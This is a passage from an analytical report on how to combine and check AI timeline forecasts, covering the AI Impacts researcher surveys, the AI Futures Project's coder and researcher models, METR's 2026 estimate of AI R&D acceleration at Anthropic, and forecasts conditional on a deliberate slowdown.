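Barnett's two medians were 22 years apart because they were for very different milestones. The largest survey of AI researchers produced two medians 69 years apart for milestones that should be almost the same. For that survey, the research organisation AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

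The tasks question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The occupations question was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and concern feasibility rather than adoption.

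The tasks question had 1,714 respondents and the occupations question had 774. Each respondent gave three points on a curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points and averaged the fitted curves, so each published forecast is a mixture across respondents.

### Why the two dates should nearly agree

Both questions ask for a maximum, because machines can do every task or every occupation only once they can do the last one on the list. Both lists are very long, so anyone answering either question should be thinking about the hardest items.

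An occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks. As Grace and colleagues point out, machines that can do every task can therefore do every occupation, or are close to it. Machines that can do every occupation might still be unable to do some tasks, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. So the date for all occupations should be about the same as the date for all tasks, or a little earlier.

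This is an example of a general test for forecasts of nested milestones. If milestone A implies milestone B, then every future in which A has arrived by some date is also a future in which B has arrived. So at every date t,

F_A(t) ≤ F_B(t)

If reaching one milestone implies reaching another, the stricter milestone can't be more probable than the other by any given date, and its median date can't be earlier. Checking whether forecasts meet these conditions requires no evidence about AI and no assumption about dependence.

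The survey's combined forecasts fail this test. The tasks curve reaches 50% in 2047, but in Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published results, the occupations curve doesn't reach 20% until 2051. By 2047, the stricter tasks milestone is therefore at least 30 percentage points more probable than the occupations milestone, which it implies.

The fitted curves aren't to blame, because the raw answers show the same problem. Half of the respondents named a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three periods. These are the probabilities:

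| Time from the survey | Every task: median (mean) | Every occupation: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% (18%) | 0% (6%) |
| 20 years | 30% (35%) | 2% (12%) |
| 40 years | 50% (55%) | not asked |
| 50 years | not asked | 10% (25%) |

The median answer gave every task a 50% chance within 40 years, but gave every occupation only 10% within 50.

Combining people's answers can't cause this failure if the same people answer both questions consistently. If each person's probability for occupations is at least as high as their probability for tasks, the average and median for occupations will also be at least as high as those for tasks. However, AI Impacts often put different versions of a question to different random groups, so few individuals may have contradicted themselves. Random groups of this size should still have similar opinions on average, so the wording or the surrounding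 questions must have changed the answers.

### What the wording might explain

Grace and colleagues say that they don't know what caused the gap. They point to two differences between the questions besides the definitions.

Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". A forecast that assumes no disruption can be higher than one that allows for it without contradiction, so this instruction can explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Suppose that a major disruption would rule out full automation before 2047. To explain the whole gap, from a 50% chance to 20%, respondents would have to give a 60% chance to such a disruption by then. If disruption only caused delays, it would have to be even more likely.

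The other difference is what respondents were asked beforehand. Before the occupations question, they forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable. They also thought of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and forecast its date. That is a good way to estimate when all occupations will be automatable, since the last one determines the date. Nothing comparable came before the tasks question, so respondents may have pictured typical tasks and underestimated how much later the hardest one would become automatable.

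Another part of the survey gives this explanation some support. Respondents estimated what fraction of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area of AI had made since they started working in it. Extending those rates gave a median of 19 years until human-level performance in a single area. The combined forecast for every task was 24 years, only five years longer. Unless all areas reach human level at nearly the same time, the last should get there much later than a typical one. The comparison is rough, because the 19-year figure assumes a constant rate of progress, and most respondents thought that progress in their area had sped up.

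The extra questions could also have biased the forecast for occupations toward dates that are too late. Someone who has just imagined the occupation that is hardest to automate might give it too much weight, or forget that the rest of the world will have changed by the time only that occupation is left. So the order of the questions may explain why the answers differ, but it doesn't show which answer is better.

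Sarma and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's definition excludes deployment. But if researchers who study these forecasts can read the phrase that way, some respondents probably did too, since "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of the economy. Deployment takes time, so those respondents would have given later dates.

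### Every task or 90% of tasks

Respondents may also have read "every task" as "nearly every task", which is a much easier milestone. Suppose there are 100 independent tasks, each with an exponential waiting time and a median of 10 years. The k-of-n formula gives these median waits:

| Tasks required out of 100 | Median wait |
|---|---|
| 90 | about 32 years |
| 99 | about 59 years |
| 100 | about 72 years |

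Dropping the last ten tasks makes the forecast 40 years earlier, and dropping only the last one makes it 13 years earlier. If progress on every task depends on the same chips and algorithms, that would bring these dates closer together. But a few very hard tasks can still make the date for all tasks much later than the date for 90% of them.

This makes the 90% threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI important, because it keeps one unusually hard task in an occupation from delaying the milestone. But the definition still covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the milestone's date is still a maximum across occupations, and a single unusually hard one would delay it.

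The three thresholds in the table are nested, because doing all 100 tasks implies doing 99, and doing 99 implies doing 90. Asking the same people about all three would therefore help check their answers. If they gave nearly the same date for 90% and 100%, either they expect AI to master the last tasks very quickly or they didn't notice the difference between the two thresholds.

### The gap in four surveys

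AI Impacts has asked both questions four times. The first three rows below come from Grace and colleagues. The figures for the latest survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| Survey | Even chance, every task | Even chance, every occupation | Gap | Occupations wait divided by tasks wait |
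|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap in the latest survey is the smallest so far, but both forecasts have also moved closer to the present, which shrinks any difference between them. The wait for every occupation has grown in each survey relative to the wait for every task, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that researchers now treat the two milestones more alike. The team behind the latest survey still isn't sure why the dates differ so much.

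The results published in September 2026 are also based on answers that researchers gave 21 months earlier, in December 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less in the venues where it looked for respondents. If those researchers expect faster progress than others, a more representative sample would make both dates earlier, though the gap might remain.

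### One headline date

Anyone who quotes the survey has to choose one of the two forecasts or report both. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven gave at least one forecast. Six of those gave only the tasks forecast, and one gave both. He concluded that presenting the results separately lets readers pick whichever one suits them, and that a single combined figure would be better.

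Seven articles are a small sample, but AI Impacts itself had shown the same preference. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) gave a headline date of 2059 for every task, a year earlier than the figure in the later paper. She added that the forecast "biasedly" left out the question about occupations. People also pick the later date when it helps their argument. A commenter on the online essay *The case for AGI by 2030* cited only the 2116 figure as evidence that experts outside the AI companies are much more conservative than the companies' chief executives.

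Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions. More people had answered the tasks question, so he resampled the occupations answers to give the two questions equal weight. He also replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points, and took the median across respondents instead of the mean. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

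These changes have different effects, which can be roughly separated. He found that the new curves made only a minimal difference to the combined forecast. The third row of the next table estimates the effect of pooling the questions if he had kept the mean. It uses straight lines between the published points of the two separate forecasts. For example, by 2080 the tasks curve is at about 66% and the occupations curve at about 35%, for an average of about 50%.

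| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, mean (estimated) | about 2037 | about 2080 | well after 2110 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's table gives 2110 for the occupations median, where the published paper has 2116, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

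Pooling the questions accounts for the later central date, because it moves the 50% point from 2047 to about 2080. Switching to the median then moves it a few years earlier. Adamczewski's results support this, since his method gives nearly the same 50% dates as the original one when he keeps the questions separate.

Using the median instead of the mean mostly changes the early and late ends of the forecast. It moves the 20% point about 11 years later and the 80% point earlier, possibly by centuries. With the mean, the pooled forecast would be at only 65% in 2110, the average of 80% for tasks and 50% for occupations. It couldn't reach 80% until the occupations curve reached at least 60%, which happens between 2110 and 2843.

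The median narrows the forecast because respondents disagree sharply. For 2080 and 2100, many of the answers about occupations are close to 0% and many others are close to 100%. Suppose 45% of people are certain that the milestone will have arrived by some date and the other 55% are certain that it won't. The mean is 45% and the median is 0%. For a date five years later, perhaps 55% are certain that it will have arrived, so the mean rises to 55% and the median jumps to 100%. A forecast based on the median can therefore look confident about the timing even though almost half of the respondents disagree with it.

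Adamczewski said that he had very low confidence that the median was an improvement. He chose it for convenience, because it gives the same answer whether you combine probabilities or dates. He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds, which Epoch AI used for its five judgements, because many respondents had answered exactly 0% or 100%. He could get round this by capping extreme answers, but the result depended heavily on the cap. With caps of roughly 10% and 90%, it was close to the ordinary mean.

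He recommended reporting the range of answers next to the combined curve to show how much the curve leaves out. The middle half of respondents gave automation a chance between 1% and 60% of happening by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

### Is the pooled date a date for anything?

One objection to pooling is that researchers didn't give 2073 as their answer for either milestone. Adamczewski considered a version of this objection, in which a purist might say that if answers change so much with the framing, expert opinion is unstable or undefined, and averaging can't fix that. He replied that the purist would have to split the results even further. People who gave years for fixed probabilities expected an even chance of every task within 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put that at 34 years. AI Impacts combines those two groups, and few people object.

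His reply works if the two questions are different ways of measuring one opinion about one event. The forecaster then doesn't know which wording measured it better, just as someone averaging models doesn't know which model is right. Each wording's weight is the forecaster's credence that it measured the opinion better. A forecaster who thinks people ignored the word "every" in the tasks question should give more weight to the occupations answers, and one who thinks people confused automation with deployment should give more weight to the tasks answers. Equal weights make sense for someone with no opinion about which wording is better.

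The coherence test also supports pooling. By 2047 the survey gives 50% for tasks and a little under 20% for occupations, but the first number can't coherently exceed the second. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of the squared changes, is to set both to their average, about 35%, which is also what an equal mixture gives. Weighting the correction by the number of respondents gives about 41%, because more than twice as many people answered the tasks question. However, this argument favours the mean over the median, and it doesn't show which original figure was closer to the truth.

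None of this would justify pooling forecasts of milestones that are known to be different. If occupations lagged behind tasks by decades, for example because the question was about adoption, 2073 would be too late for tasks and too early for occupations.

### A dashboard of AGI forecasts

Goodheart Labs runs a dashboard that combines forecasts of different milestones. It draws on questions about AGI from Metaculus, Manifold (a play-money market) and Kalshi (a real-money exchange). On 23 May 2026 its combined median was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. The questions define AGI differently, and the definitions greatly affect the forecasts. The medians of the two Metaculus questions described in the previous section were almost five years apart in June 2026.

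A weighted average of such forecasts is a mixture over definitions of "AGI", where each weight is the probability that the word refers to that definition. The result can be useful. Suppose an executive promises to give away half her wealth "when AGI arrives" without defining AGI. If a weak definition has a 70% chance of being met by 2030, a strong one has a 30% chance, and she is equally likely to mean either, then the chance that her condition will be met by 2030 is 50%.

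Once she explains what she meant, the chance becomes 70% or 30%, and the 50% is no longer useful. Similarly, someone planning for a particular effect of AI already knows which milestone matters to them. A school deciding whether to keep teaching translation needs the date for AI that translates well, and a builder needs the date for robots that can work on a building site, so an average of the two dates isn't useful to either.

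Averaging over milestones uses the same formula as averaging over models, but evidence affects the weights differently. A model loses credibility if it gives transformative AI a very low probability of arriving before 2040 and transformative AI arrives in 2032. But if a weak definition of AGI is met in 2028 and a strong one in 2036, the dates don't show which definition is right. Only information about what people mean by "AGI" can change the weights on the definitions.

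The average also may not have a clear outcome to score it against. Suppose the weak definition has been met and the strong one has a 30% chance of being met by the end of 2030. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 65%. If the strong definition still hasn't been met when 2030 ends, the combined figure is 50%, and it isn't clear whether the forecast event happened, because only one of the two definitions was met.

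A combined date can move later because AI has reached a milestone. Suppose a dashboard averages one question with a median of 2028 and another with a median of 2034, and drops questions when they resolve. If the first milestone arrives on schedule in 2028, only the 2034 question is left, so the headline date moves later. Keeping resolved questions avoids this jump, but then part of the forecast is about the past.

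The interval is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If everyone were certain that the weak milestone would arrive in 2028 and the strong one in 2036, the equal mixture would still have an 80% interval from 2028 to 2036. That eight-year range would come entirely from the ambiguity of the word "AGI". The dashboard's 16-year interval in May 2026 combined this ambiguity with uncertainty about technology, and its endpoints don't show how much came from each.

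It helps to sort the questions by strictness and apply the coherence test before averaging. Suppose one market gives a 40% chance that AI will be able to do every remote job by 2032, and another gives a 45% chance that it will be able to do every job by then. These prices contradict each other, because an AI that can do every job can also do every remote job. Averaging them to 42.5% would hide the contradiction. A trader could exploit it by buying "yes" on remote jobs for 40 cents and "no" on all jobs for 55 cents, where each contract pays a dollar if it is correct. At least one contract must pay, and both do if AI can do every remote job but not every other job. The trader therefore spends 95 cents and is certain to get back at least a dollar.

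The trade is safe only if meeting the stricter question's rules guarantees meeting the looser one's. The two Metaculus questions don't have this relationship, despite their names. Only the weak question requires *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a system could count as general AI without counting as weakly general AI. If the general question's median became the earlier of the two, that might only mean forecasters expect a robot to build the model car before anyone tests a system on the game.

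## Several methods and successive milestones: the AI Futures Project's forecasts, 2025–2026

Averaging questions about different milestones hides the order in which they should arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, forecasts separate milestones in sequence: AI automates coding first, then AI research, then the rest of office work. The group has also used several methods to date the first milestone, so combining its forecasts requires a mixture for the methods and a sum of waiting times for the milestones. Between April 2025 and November 2026 the group changed its approach three times, and its medians moved later and then much earlier.

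### The two models behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Two accompanying models forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that does the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply.

The time-horizon model is based on the trend in AI time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it, that the AI can complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The forecaster chooses the horizon a superhuman coder would need, then extends the trend to estimate when AI will reach it.

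The benchmarks-and-gaps model first forecasts when AI will reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. An AI at that level would still fall short of a superhuman coder, partly because real projects involve far more code than the tests. The model estimates how long each remaining gap will take to close and adds those times to the RE-Bench date.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports medians of 2027 and 2028 for the two models. Both models forecast the same event, so a mixture is the right way to combine them, and the mixture's median must lie between 2027 and 2028.

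Lifland's own median was 2030. He allowed for the chance that the models were flawed or left out important factors, and he gave some weight to other approaches, which mostly gave later dates. Such an all-things-considered forecast adds another component to the mixture. If the two models together gave 60% by 2030 and everything else gave 20%, Lifland would reach 50% by giving everything else a quarter of the weight.

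### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a critic who writes under the name titotal published a long review of the two models. Lifland had given a 45% chance that growth in the time horizon would be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Among other criticisms, titotal argued that no data supported this and that the particular curve used was arbitrary.

The time needed to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, depends heavily on the shape. The table gives this time for each shape when the first doubling takes five months.

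| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| One second | 114 months | 45 months |

In the right-hand column, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so the AI reaches any horizon by then. An AI that starts with a horizon 3,600 times shorter reaches the target horizon only 11 months later. The measured starting point therefore has little effect on the arrival date on this curve, although it is the best-supported input.

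Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He argued that an AI able to do 100-year tasks should need little extra skill to do 1,000-year tasks, whereas going from one-day to ten-day tasks takes a real gain in skill. He also said that someone who accepted the other inputs but was very confident that growth wasn't superexponential would still get more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

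So the time-horizon model was a mixture over curve shapes, and the probability of an early date depended on the weight given to the accelerating curve, much as the probability of early years in Cotra's forecast depended on the lifetime anchor. If the steady curve gave a 15% chance by the end of 2027 and the accelerating curve gave 50%, a 45% weight on the accelerating curve would produce a combined probability of 31%, and a 20% weight would produce 22%.

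titotal also found a conflict between the inputs to the two models. The dates that the authors gave for top scores on RE-Bench didn't fit the time horizons AI would have reached by then on METR's trend. Models in a mixture may contradict each other, but the same people had chosen both sets of inputs, and the contradiction concerned what they themselves expected over the next year or two. Averaging the outputs would have hidden it.

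Lifland accepted this point. He thought RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model at all, and said it was left over from a version that predated METR's work on time horizons. Titotal had also criticised the choice to adjust the RE-Bench date by judgement instead of using a fitted curve. Lifland defended that choice because a curve that levelled off at a score of 0.5 made no sense to him when reference solutions already scored 1.0.

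The group awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. By then it had revised versions of the models with medians of 2029 and 2030, though these still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of the milestone being reached by the end of 2027. The parameter estimates mattered at least as much as these corrections. Forecasters at FutureSearch had used the original framework with their own estimates and got a median of 2032. Lifland conceded that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts.

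### Adding waits between milestones

A superhuman coder isn't the end of the sequence. To date a later milestone, the forecaster adds the wait for each further step:

T = T₁ + W₂ + W₃ + … + Wₙ

T₁ is the date of the first milestone, and each W is the wait from one milestone to the next. The average of the total is the sum of the averages, whether or not the waits are independent. This doesn't hold for medians. In the first section, the two waits each had a median of 10 years, but their sum had a median of about 24 years.

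Adding the most likely time for each step doesn't give the most likely total either. A reader made this point in the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* after hearing that the scenario's authors had repeatedly asked what was most likely to happen next. When waiting times have a long tail of late values, this method gives too early a date. The error is extreme with exponential waits, because each step is most likely to happen immediately. For five such steps averaging a year each, the most likely times add up to zero, but the total is most likely to be about four years, with a median of 4.7. One of the authors replied that by "mode" they meant only the single year they considered most likely for the milestone.

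Dependence has a different effect on a sum than on a minimum or maximum. The table uses the same five steps.

| Total wait for five one-year steps | 10% chance within | Median | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.4 years | 4.7 years | 8.0 years |
| All early or all late together | 0.5 years | 3.5 years | 11.5 years |

The average is five years in both rows. Shared causes make the total vary more, because when the first step is quick, the others tend to be quick too. A forecaster who treats the steps as independent will understate both the chance that AI development completes them all very quickly and the chance that it takes a decade.

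Newspapers also confused the mode with the median when reporting the group's later forecasts. Several articles in early 2026 compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the output of a new model run once with every parameter at its median. Such a run does not necessarily give the median of the full simulation. The website also showed Lifland's parameters by default, and reporters mistook the result for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

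### One model for the whole sequence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier models with a single simulation running from coding automation to superintelligence. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which is slightly weaker than the superhuman coder. It arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the next stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing good ideas and experiments. Automated research then speeds up further progress.

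The December model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the 2025 models had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much partly automated research speeds up progress. Each run of the simulation produces all the dates, so a run with fast algorithmic progress tends to reach the automated coder early and the later milestones soon after. The model therefore includes some of the dependence between milestones that the bottom row of the table exaggerates.

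The forecasters still adjusted the model's output. In January 2026, Lifland put the automated coder about 1.5 years later than the model's median. He put "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, 1.5 years earlier than the model did, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. Together, the changes brought his two medians about three years closer to each other, which a single correction to the whole timeline could not have done.

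By April 2026 the authors had begun to move their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

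| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median, automated coder | Lifland's median, automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

### Horizon, uplift and revenue

One weakness of the time horizon as a measure was that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an automated coder requires.

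Their favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. If the excess doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where U_now is the present uplift and U_AC the uplift at which a company could do without human coders. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings or 21 months, and so an automated coder arrives in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

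| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 required instead of 20 | September 2028 |

The authors give uplift the most weight for two reasons. Uncertainty about the requirement shifts this forecast by only a few months. Uplift should also follow a nearly exponential path as effective compute grows, so the curve's shape matters less than it did in the dispute with titotal.

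The present uplift is the weak input, because two estimates of it span most of the table. An internal survey at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave an average of 4 in April 2026, but employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

The revenue method assumes that the leading developer's annual revenue grows exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. So far, revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster guesses how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder, and the model calculates when AI would reach the corresponding score. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers, so this method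 measures coding ability less directly than the other two methods.

Each author runs the model separately with each method, gives the methods weights, and takes the mixture.

Kokotajlo found it striking that his three methods gave nearly the same date "independently", and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than that word suggests, because he chose the inputs to all three methods, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Each method also estimates only the compute requirement. The same projection of effective compute turns all three requirements into dates, so an error in that projection would move every date in the same direction.

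Treating correlated errors as independent makes the average of several forecasts look more precise than it is. If each of three methods has an error of 18 months, the average of their dates has an error of about 10 months when the errors are independent and about 15 months when their correlation is 0.6. A mixture of three identical curves is more cautious because it keeps the full 18-month spread. Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence was an adjustment to the mixture.

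The final forecasts were still far apart, mostly at the late end:

| August 2026, automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead's adjustments show how an all-things-considered forecast can use the operations in this report's earlier cases. His model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. He would have got the same numbers by giving six-sevenths of the weight to his model and one-seventh to a scenario with no chance of an automated coder before 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035.

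For the wait between an automated coder and TED-AI, he drew an upper limit at random in each run: two years, five years, ten years or none. He used the shorter of this limit and the model's wait, to account for forms of automation that the model left out. For example, if the model's wait was eight years and the limit was five, TED-AI came five years after the automated coder. In a quarter of runs he also set a minimum wait of six months, to allow for steps that can't be sped up. He then added the resulting wait to the automated coder's date to get the date of TED-AI.

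The August update also clarified that all dates from then on would assume AI development went as fast as was technically feasible. Before then, the authors had never settled whether their forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some of them had assumed that nobody would. Part of any change between their earlier and later medians may come from this clarification.

### METR's report and the update of 10 November 2026

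Less than three months later, a single report from METR moved the forecasts by years. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company examining internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

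The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

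METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

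Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Roughly, 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 over 1, and adding 80% of that increase to 1 gives 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.6 for METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3. The 1.7 applies to overall progress, which also depends on computing power, so researchers' productivity would have to rise by much more than 1.7 times to produce it.

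In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. In response, the forecasters made several simple extrapolations and filtered the existing model's simulated futures, keeping only those that matched METR's estimate. The forecasts below are for a superhuman AI researcher, which arrives when a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

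| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Filter the model for 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

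Filtering is a form of reweighting in which each simulated future starts with equal weight and those that don't match the observation drop to zero. The authors didn't change the distributions of the model's parameters, so the result describes a small group of unusual runs from the August model. In the typical surviving run, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the authors also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the surviving runs gave later dates.

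Filtering can't move weight to a model with a different structure, even though a result this unlikely under a model is a reason to suspect that model's structure. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. The simple extrapolations help with this, although most of them also rely on data from Anthropic.

A filter at 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as if it were exact. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a true acceleration near 1.7 and 96% to one near 1.2. If METR would report a doubling 60% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, its report should raise the 4% to only 20%. The group had other evidence and some reason to assign a higher probability, but a filtered median of February 2027 assumes the 1.7 is correct and leaves out the uncertainty about it.

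The group didn't adopt that date. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. For TED-AI, the authors' estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Those forecasts imply very short waits between successive milestones. Someone who gives the researcher a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and TED-AI a 50% chance, must expect TED-AI by that date in five of every seven cases where the researcher arrives by then. This is only reasonable if automated research speeds up progress as much as it does in the model.

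### Replies to the November update

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility. He also thought forecasters should have made much of this update months earlier, based on what AI companies were already saying. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup.

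If he is right, the sudden change in November reflects how forecasters use evidence as well as how fast AI is improving. Small differences in acceleration also produce large differences in extrapolated dates, so a few new data points can move a median by years.

Ramez Naam raised a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared benchmark time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had released on their staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, AI handled real research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI (after he adjusted for faulty tasks and tools) and about 9 minutes long at Google. Benchmark extrapolations gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long, and the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

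A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems, because it is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam found that OpenAI's real-world horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening. This is good evidence against using the time horizon to predict when the automated coder will arrive. It is less direct evidence against using coding uplift, because engineers can work much faster with an AI even if they have to correct it every 15 minutes.

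Naam's criticism does apply to METR's estimate, since Anthropic's index also measures performance on benchmarks. He added that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to higher spending and other inputs. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with Anthropic catching up, though METR also considered the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. With 1.4 and the same 80%, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, which would have been much less surprising under Kokotajlo's August model.

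### From a conditional forecast to an actual date

The condition in the November forecast excludes pauses and agreed limits on the pace of development, whether by companies or governments. It doesn't exclude unplanned delays, such as the wars and recessions on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list, so the forecast must still account for them.

A deliberate slowdown was a real possibility when the update appeared. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for one in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). By early December Amodei had published a second essay, on what legislation should contain, which Mowshowitz summarised in *AI #197* (2026). The forecasters were also urging a pause.

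Forecasting when the milestone will actually arrive therefore requires a probability for each policy. Only one policy will be in force, so the right way to combine the forecasts conditional on each policy is a mixture weighted by those probabilities.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Without a slowdown, the chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives is 30% by mid-2027, 60% by the end of 2027, 80% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2030. In one slowdown scenario, progress continues at half speed from January 2027. In another, progress stops for three years from the same date, then resumes at its original speed.

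| Policy | Probability | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
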